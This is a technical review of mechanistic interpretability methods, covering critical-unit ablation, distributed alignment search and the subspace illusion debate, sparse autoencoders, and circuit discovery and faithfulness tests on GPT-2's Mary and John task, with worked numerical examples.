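A few units can also be necessary for almost everything a model does. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for such units in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and then set the top-ranked units to zero one after another. They stopped when perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, had risen at least tenfold.

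Removing three of more than 1.1 billion units was enough to severely damage one 72-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 required removing seven, which raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text to 3.9 million from 5.4. The damage usually appeared abruptly as more units were removed. In a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 without the highest-ranked unit, 0.46 without the top two, and 0.000005 without the top three.

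These results contradict the idea that large networks always degrade gracefully, but they do not localise a capability, because a model that can no longer predict ordinary text fails every test posed in words. These units resemble the transistors in the MOS 6502 whose loss stopped every game from running.

The method may also exaggerate how much the models need these units. Most of the critical units were outputs of MLP blocks, and ranking units by the size of their change favours outliers with very large activations. The damage may come from zeroing such outliers, as Hanna and colleagues suggested for the "language units". Qin and colleagues argue that their units are not simply outliers in scale, but replacing the activations with more typical values instead of zero would test this more directly.

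The number of critical units also varies widely. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar collapse in two vision-language models built on versions of the same language model, Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5 collapsed after about 5 neurons were ablated, and InstructBLIP after about 1,200. The degree of concentration evidently depends on the particular trained model, so a count from one model is a poor guide to another.

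### Directions and layers

The weakest premise is that localising a capability means finding units, because a component can also be a direction. In the three-feature example, the features can be localised to directions but not to neurons. Removing the direction for dogs from the state makes dogs unreadable and leaves French text and money at ¾, and removing either of the other directions has the equivalent effect. None of these removals merges two features, whereas silencing the second neuron did.

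The separation is imperfect because the directions overlap, so removing one weakens the other features by a quarter. With many features in a high-dimensional space, the side effects on any one feature can be much smaller. A researcher also has to find the right directions first, because the architecture does not specify them.

Steinberg and Gal's experiments on reading text in images show the same contrast in a real model. Disabling the attention heads most selective for writing impaired this ability far less than removing a few directions at one layer. The result for directions indicates that much of the ability passes through a small subspace at that layer, although it seems widely distributed when judged by those heads.

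Patching a whole layer can also find a distinction that is spread across many neurons. If every neuron in one MLP block carries a little of the distinction and no other block carries any, patching that block finds it, even though testing the neurons one at a time may not. The result is less informative than finding a direction, because many tasks share the same block. Duplicate pathways remain a problem whether researchers test directions or layers.

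## Searching for directions and subspaces instead of neurons

Researchers search for such directions in two main ways. Distributed alignment search starts from a guess about what the network computes and looks for a subspace that behaves like one variable in that guess. Sparse autoencoders split recorded activations into directions without such a guess.

### Distributed alignment search

Suppose a researcher thinks that a network decides whether two statements are both true by storing their truth values, V₁ and V₂, separately and then computing V₁ AND V₂. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, the researcher needs to find the part of the network that stores V₁.

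Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces part of the base run's state h:

h′ = h + P(h_source − h)

where P projects onto the subspace under test. This is activation patching limited to a subspace. If the subspace is a single direction v of length 1, the formula becomes

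h′ = h + ((h_source − h) · v) v

and everything at right angles to v keeps its value from the base run.

The experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm by running it on the base input with the variable set to its value on the source input. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm then give the same output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all variables means every possible intervention has the same effect in both.

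Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of two neurons. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping V₁ makes the algorithm compute true AND true, so it predicts "true". The base state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source state is (0.60, 1.28). Patching the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network wrongly outputs "false". Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

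Patching the first neuron makes the network's output match the algorithm's on 15 of the 16 input pairs, and patching the direction makes it match on all 16. The neuron's IIA of 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the unpatched network would already match on 12 pairs. An IIA should therefore be compared with the unpatched network's score.

Nobody knows the right direction in a real layer beforehand, so DAS learns a rotation of the layer's state by gradient descent until swapping the chosen coordinates has the effects that the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. The remaining coordinates hold activity that is not part of the algorithm, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. The experimenter chooses the size of the subspace in DAS, but a later version, Boundless DAS, learns it (*Interpretability at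 Scale*, 2023).

### Algorithms with the same answers

Geiger and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are both true, while A, B, C, C is false. They tested three algorithms that all solve this task perfectly and differ only in what they store on the way. The table gives the best IIA for each, where guessing gives about 0.50:

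| What the algorithm stores | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Best group of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

DAS found the comparisons in the network's first layer, but a search limited to groups of neurons would have suggested that the network does not store them. These results are the best of several settings and runs, measured on the data that DAS trained on, so they are somewhat inflated.

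Even a perfect IIA can leave it unclear what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as "in a car" follows from "in a taxi". A subspace in layer 9 matched a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. Inside it, they found a smaller subspace that matched the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Layer 9 had apparently stored the two words, and later layers worked out their relation. The same check on the object-comparison network gave an IIA of only 0.51, so that network did seem to store the comparison itself.

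### The subspace illusion

A search over all directions can also find a direction that changes the answer even though the network does not normally use it. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the input, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Neither number contributes to the network's answers.

Now patch along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71), from a run with state (1, 0) into a run with state (−1, 0). The two states differ by (2, 0), whose dot product with v is 1.41, and 1.41v is (1, 1). The patched state is therefore

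(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The unused first number differs between the runs, and the diagonal transfers that difference to the second number.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their version, a third neuron does the real work. An input x produces the state (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. With a base input of −1 and a source input of 1, patching has these effects:

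| What the experimenter patches | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Third neuron | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First and second neurons together | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Diagonal between the first and second | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

Patching the diagonal changes the output exactly as patching the third neuron does. This effect is misleading, because patching both of the neurons that make up the diagonal changes nothing, and no input produces the state (0, 1, −1).

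MLP blocks can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each block maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers in the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' state have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example on the Mary and John task, using the position of the correct name in the opening clause as the variable. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and the name movers in later layers read it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them, but it contributed little in earlier patching experiments.

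They ran DAS on that block's neurons and, separately, on the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped the position variable between prompts and measured

effect = 1 − (patched logit difference / original logit difference)

At 0% the patch does nothing, and at 100% it brings the two names level. They also split each direction into a part that later components can read and a part that they cannot:

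| What the experimenters patched | Effect | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal. It loses most of its effect when the part that no later component can read is removed, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the original answer. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in both comparisons. For that direction, "readable" means readable by the three name movers, because every part of the stream can be read by at least one later component.

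Makelov and colleagues found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require the block to have learned anything about names. They also found directions in GPT-2 XL's MLP blocks that, when patched, changed the model's answers to factual prompts, for example from Paris to Rome for the Eiffel Tower's location, although patching the whole block had a negligible effect.

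They expect such directions in almost any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the stream itself, which every update at a token position has to pass through. They also recommend gathering evidence beyond a direction's effect on the output. For example, their residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, far higher than two random directions would have. The heads known to supply the position information also wrote to the residual-stream direction.

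### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these directions as a result of the geometry of distributed codes. Real inputs produce states that vary along certain directions, and these need not be orthogonal to the directions that have no effect on later layers. A good direction can therefore have a large component that doesn't affect later layers.

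Their counterexample uses the network with three neurons. The direction of the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), splits into an unreadable part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the readable part alone gives only 20% of the full effect, so the test would reject the one neuron that produces the output.

The result depends on the length of the readable part, which is 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale this length to 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their counterexample, but it removes the counterexample, because the rescaled direction gives 100% of the effect. However, the rescaled test is no better at exposing the diagonal, since the diagonal's readable part points the same way and also gives 100%. The output is a single number that depends on only one direction, so any direction with a readable part passes. The test is more informative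 in GPT-2, where the readable parts of MLP directions can point many different ways.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction in GPT-2 does anything worth explaining. It changed only 4.2% of the answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, and they read this as a failed search. A score based on logit differences can be large even when the answer does not change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the model still gives the right name. Makelov and colleagues had defended their score by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three shifts of this size together would reliably change the answer.

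The objection to the factual prompts is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only makes the model give the source prompt's answer would pass this test but might not work for any other fact.

Both groups agree on where the position information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had an IIA of 70%, compared with 4% for the MLP's neurons. They then traced the information to that layer's attention heads. The heads' combined output reached 48%, but every head tested alone scored 0%, and the two heads that Wang and colleagues had singled out scored less than 20% together. This suggests the signal is spread over the layer's heads. A head that scored 0% may still carry some of it, because IIA counts only changed answers and a single head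 may shift the logits without changing the answer.

How widely a representation appears to be spread also depends on the search method. On name position, Boundless DAS did about as well as a single direction, but it used about 15% of the dimensions and spread its weight more evenly across the attention heads.

The remaining disagreement is about which parts of a network count as real. Rotating the hidden layer of the three-neuron network turns the diagonal into an ordinary neuron, and Makelov and colleagues concede that calling it illusory is artificial there. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider the boundary between the MLP and the residual stream meaningful because attention heads and MLP blocks tend to have different functions. Wu and colleagues hold that a network can have several correct descriptions,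 and would treat such a direction, if well supported, as a discovery about hidden causal structure.

The MLP block may contain two real position signals that cancel each other out, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, since strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in block after block. The −8% for the whole block favours their view if the question is what supports the capability when the model runs normally. The direction can steer the answer, but the block's ordinary variation between these prompts does not help produce it.

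### Alignment without the linear restriction

DAS only rotates the state before swapping coordinates, but the general definition of an alignment allows any invertible map φ. One applies φ to both states, swaps some coordinates, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to the network's own activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under assumptions that most networks roughly meet. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give different inputs different states and, for each possible answer, must have some state that leads to it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

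A swap can produce the answer the algorithm predicts even if the network never computed the variable. If the network acts as a lookup table, with a different state for every input, φ can put the variable's value in one coordinate and a label for the input in the others. Swapping the first coordinate then combines one input's label with another input's value. No input normally produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused state, including one that leads to the predicted answer.

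Sutter and colleagues tested this with maps made from reversible neural networks. On the object-comparison task, rotations gave much lower interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. Non-linear maps had nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so IIA no longer gave evidence about where the network stores the comparisons. In a network with random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA above 80%.

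They repeated the experiment on the Mary and John task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm stored one variable, the order of the names. The two smallest models never learned the task, and the largest began to do it only around training step 3,000. Yet non-linear maps gave a perfect alignment for every model before training. In the largest model, a linear map came close to perfect alignment only at the end of training.

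These scores came from test examples that were not used to train the maps, so testing on new examples does not by itself protect against the problem. However, even the non-linear maps stayed around 50% for the algorithm that stores which object comes first, probably because they were too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

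The evidence from any DAS result therefore rests partly on the assumption of linearity. A rotation cannot compare two names or look up an answer, so if a rotation gives a good alignment, the network is still doing most of the computation. A map that isn't restricted to be linear can do the computation itself, as a powerful probe can. But networks may store some variables non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they do, so a failed linear search shows only that the variable is not available in a linear subspace of the size and place tested. Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

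Alignment searches need the same random-network control as probes, even when they use only rotations. Geiger and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large layer contains so many random directions that some happen to change the output as the hypothesized algorithm predicts.

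### Sparse autoencoders

DAS can only test variables that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … from a large collection of a model's states, and usually has more directions than the state has dimensions, to allow for superposition. In a common design, it computes an activation for each direction and rebuilds the state from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

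h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants to minimise

|h − rebuilt h|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity, so most of the fᵢ are zero on any one input. Researchers usually fix the length of each dᵢ, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

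A researcher can then intervene on each direction as a component. Ablating feature i means replacing h with h − fᵢdᵢ, and patching it means adding (fᵢ on the source input − fᵢ)dᵢ to h. Both leave unchanged the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. If the researcher runs the model on the rebuilt state instead, any change in behaviour may be due to the missing part.

The training objective contains nothing about what the model does with a state. Suppose a state records the shape and colour of an object, with circle = (1, 0), square = (−1, 0), red = (0, 1) and blue = (0, −1). A red circle gives the state (1, 1). One dictionary could contain these four directions. Another could contain four diagonal directions, one for each combination of shape and colour:

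| | Separate shapes and colours | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Features active for a red circle | Circle at 1, red at 1 | Red circle at 1.41 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| State after removing the feature that responds to red | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both dictionaries rebuild every state exactly, and the penalty favours the one with combined features. But if the next layer uses only colour, separate features for colour and shape describe the computation better. Removing "red circle" would remove the shape as well as the colour, so an experimenter using the combined features could wrongly conclude that shape and colour form a single unit in the model.

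This ambiguity occurs in practice. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who showed that autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, and Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features can differ between separately trained autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy remain reproducible. The two dictionaries in the example share no direction but span the same plane. In such a case, a claim about the plane is safer than a claim about any one feature.

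Interpretable features are also weak evidence that a model has learned something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Such features may reflect only patterns in the text, which probably also explain why sentiment probes succeeded on a BERT with random weights. The same review distinguishes between many dictionaries fitting the same activations and several pathways each being able to produce a behaviour. Researchers can narrow the choice of dictionary by restricting which ones they accept, but they need more targeted interventions to deal with redundant pathways.

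The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compared DAS with sparse autoencoders. In one track, researchers choose features to represent a variable from a known algorithm, and the benchmark scores how well those features carry the variable when activations are swapped between runs. DAS did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Part of DAS's advantage comes from training on swaps like those in the test, whereas an autoencoder is trained without the variable. An autoencoder feature that matches the researcher's variable poorly may still match a distinction the model uses. But researchers who already have a specific variable in mind can't assume that an autoencoder has isolated it.

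## Circuits, and whether the located set is the only one

A subspace shows where a network stores something at one point in its processing, but most behaviours need several components that pass information to one another. A circuit describes such a behaviour as a set of components and the connections between them.

To search for circuits, researchers treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads from it. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges because every component reads the sum of everything before it. A head uses this sum to compute queries and keys, which together determine the positions it attends to, and values, which determine what it copies from them. Counting the query, key and value inputs separately gives 32,491 edges.

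### Three criteria for a circuit

A circuit cannot run alone, because its components still expect input from the rest of the network. Experimenters therefore run the whole network and ablate everything outside the circuit. Let F(C) be the mean logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) the mean logit difference of the full model. "\ K" means that the experimenter also ablates the components in K. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

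- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every set K of components in C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which ablating v as well as K changes F a lot.

In the OR network, a circuit that contains only A is faithful, since A can produce the output without B. It is not complete, because removing K = {A} makes the circuit output 0 while the full network still outputs 1 through B. The circuit that contains both A and B is complete. It is also minimal, even though removing either component alone has no effect, because each component matters once the other is gone.

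Completeness is expensive to check, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

### The circuit for the Mary and John task

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads into seven groups. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the groups do the following:

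| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The token after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads and induction heads | 7 in total | The second "John" | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | The last token | Pass on this signal, which makes the name movers attend less to "John" |
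| Name movers | 3 | The last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The last token | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The last token | Do more of the copying when the name movers are gone |

Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token after it, "went", because the previous-token heads have marked that token as following "John".

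The signal that reaches the name movers contains both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, but the position matters more. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs that carried a different position. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

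If this account is right and the model eliminates whichever name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to answer "John" by mistake. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about "Mary" after both names were mentioned and before "John" gives something away. The model then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

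The circuit did well on two of the three criteria. Its logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the behaviour. For every head, there was also some set K for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The results on completeness were mixed. The circuit and the model responded similarly when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. But when they built the removed set K one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap between circuit and model, they found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

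Testing faithfulness alone would not have revealed such omissions. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. This may be because the simpler circuit leaves out the two negative name movers, which work against the right answer. But removing random subsets of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

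The 87% also depends on components outside the circuit, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks intact. The model could not do the task when they disabled every MLP block after the first layer.

### Automated search

Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits in 2023. The basic idea is to remove edges one by one:

1. Start with the full network and choose a threshold for how much its output may change.
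2. Beginning near the output, replace the signal on one edge with its value from a corrupted prompt.
3. If the output changes by less than the threshold, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat for every other edge. The edges that remain are the circuit.

The order in which a search tests components for removal can determine which circuit it finds. In the OR network, a search that starts with A removes it, because B still produces the output, and then has to keep B. A search that starts with B keeps A instead. Both circuits are faithful, but neither shows that the network has two pathways.

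This procedure needs at least one run per edge, so researchers often rank edges by their estimated effects instead. Edge attribution patching applies the gradient approximation to edges. For an edge from component u to component v,

estimated effect = (u_corrupted − u_clean) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

where u stands for the component's output and m for the logit difference. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

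A refinement called integrated gradients is more accurate when the response curve has flat stretches, because it averages the slope over several points between the two runs. In the earlier attention example, the weight falls by almost exactly 1. The slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.0009, while the average slope at five evenly spaced points predicts 1.05.

A third approach learns a mask, which assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the output the same while bringing as many of them as possible close to 0. Unlike the other two methods, this approach evaluates many edges together.

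### Comparing search methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on four language models. The tasks were the Mary and John task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. They defined faithfulness as a ratio,

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. They measured f for circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and drew a curve of f against circuit size. The area under this curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best.

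If f were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2, which counts as better than a perfect match, while CMD would be 0.2, which counts as worse. Leaving out heads that oppose the right answer can therefore improve CPR but worsen CMD.

The table gives CMD for three combinations of task and model. The last column is for a model that the experimenters trained to contain a known circuit for the Mary and John task. This column gives the AUC for ranking that circuit's edges above the others, so higher is better in that column.

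| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Whole nodes, ranked by gradient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Edges, each patched exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Edges, ranked by gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Edges, ranked by integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
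| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Ranking edges by integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark. Selecting whole nodes did badly because including a node adds all its outgoing edges, so the circuit cannot be small.

Patching each edge exactly often did worse than the gradient methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that running it on fewer examples, which they had to do because it is slow, may have hurt its results. They also point out that the effect of changing each edge alone may not predict the effect of changing many together.

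Results on the known circuit raise a further doubt about faithfulness scores, because a method that finds more faithful circuits may be no better at finding the edges the model uses. When Mueller and colleagues replaced counterfactual activations with mean activations in the gradient method, its AUC on the known circuit rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78, but its CMD on GPT-2 small worsened from 0.03 to 0.29. This evidence is limited because the two scores come from different models and only one model had a known circuit. The benchmark also tests every circuit with counterfactual activations, which favours searches that use them too.

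*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for locating circuits. One team averaged the scores from several search methods. Another resampled the training prompts many times and dropped edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. A third scored whole paths from input to output.

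Averaging gave the highest CPR on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. A score this high means that the circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does, so they isolate the helpful components well but do not reproduce the model's behaviour.

The gains in CMD were uneven, and they were small because the best scores were already close to zero. The method that dropped unstable edges matched or beat earlier methods on several tasks, but it did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 where simple gradient ranking had scored 0.09. Path scoring had a CMD of 0.02 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen2.5.

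### How the ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score describes a circuit together with a way of ablating everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that an experimenter has to make:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only some
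- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues described the Mary and John circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole nodes. That test leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the median share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered rose from about 87% to well over 100%. Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with means.

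Two tests with the same goal can also differ in which paths carry clean information. One runs the clean prompt and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, so clean information can flow only through the circuit. The other runs a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's components to their clean values. These components then send clean information to every later component that reads their output, including those outside the circuit.

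Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation method partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. Mean ablation, for example, removes only what varies across the chosen dataset. If every prompt in the dataset has the same grammar, the ablated parts still supply the grammar, and the circuit only has to pick the name. A score of 87% therefore means little unless the researcher states what the rest of the network was still contributing.

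### Statistical tests of a circuit

Scores also need a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into three statistical tests:

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to have the higher score.
- *Independence.* With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
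- *Minimality.* Removing any edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the experimenters add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new edges.

One study tested six circuits, including two that programmers had built directly into a model's weights and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

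| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a program's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four discovered circuits are still far from random. Shi and colleagues ran more lenient tests that compare a circuit with randomly drawn ones, and they describe the discovered circuits as only partly meeting the ideal. Removing 20% of the edges from two of these circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

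The Mary and John circuit fails Shi and colleagues' minimality test, although Wang and colleagues found that every head contributes. Shi and colleagues remove one edge from an otherwise intact circuit, so an edge that has a backup looks unnecessary. Wang and colleagues remove other heads first, so removing a backup can then have an effect. In the OR network, a circuit with both A and B would fail the first kind of test and pass the second.

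A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. All three tests use the null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit can pass more easily when the sample is small. The equivalence test also measures only how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. A circuit that does far better than the model on half the prompts and far worse on the rest would pass, although it behaves very differently from the model.

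### Many perfect explanations of one small network

These tests evaluate one proposed circuit at a time, so they do not show whether another circuit would have done equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines this in networks small enough to check every possibility. It borrows the term identifiability from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests applied.

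The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The experimenters trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

In the circuit-first search, the experimenters looked for the location before the algorithm. They listed every possible subnetwork, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that always gave the right answer. They found 85 of these perfect circuits, then tried to read each neuron in them as a logic gate, working forwards from the inputs.

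A neuron can have several consistent readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. Someone who counts activations above 0.5 as "on" will read the neuron as OR, while someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will read it as AND. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 complete readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

The algorithm-first search starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for its variables in the network, as distributed alignment search does. Many algorithms compute XOR. One computes (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and another computes (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). The experimenters tested only two candidates, trying to match each one's intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, with at least one for each algorithm. By this standard, the network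 implements two different algorithms, each in several places.

The experimenters repeated both searches on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, trained on various logic gates:

| Search | Median number of explanations, width 2 | Median number of explanations, width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The medians leave out networks where a search found no explanation. The circuit-first counts are also too low, because the experimenters had time to check only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network.

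Many of the 85 perfect circuits may overlap heavily, because adding one harmless neuron to a perfect circuit produces another that is counted separately. But the 159 mappings are already minimal, and they still include two different algorithms. The paper also reports that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

### The objection that these are toy networks

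A network with six hidden neurons and one trivial task has more capacity than it needs, so unusually many different explanations may fit it. A large language model has to use its components for many tasks, which could reduce the number of explanations that fit.

One of the experiments supports this objection. In networks of width 3, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of logic gates trained together rose from one to four, but did not fall significantly further with five or six. Training on more tasks therefore reduced the ambiguity without removing it. Increasing the width, however, raised the number of explanations. Large models are wider and also learn more tasks, and these experiments cannot show which effect would dominate in them.

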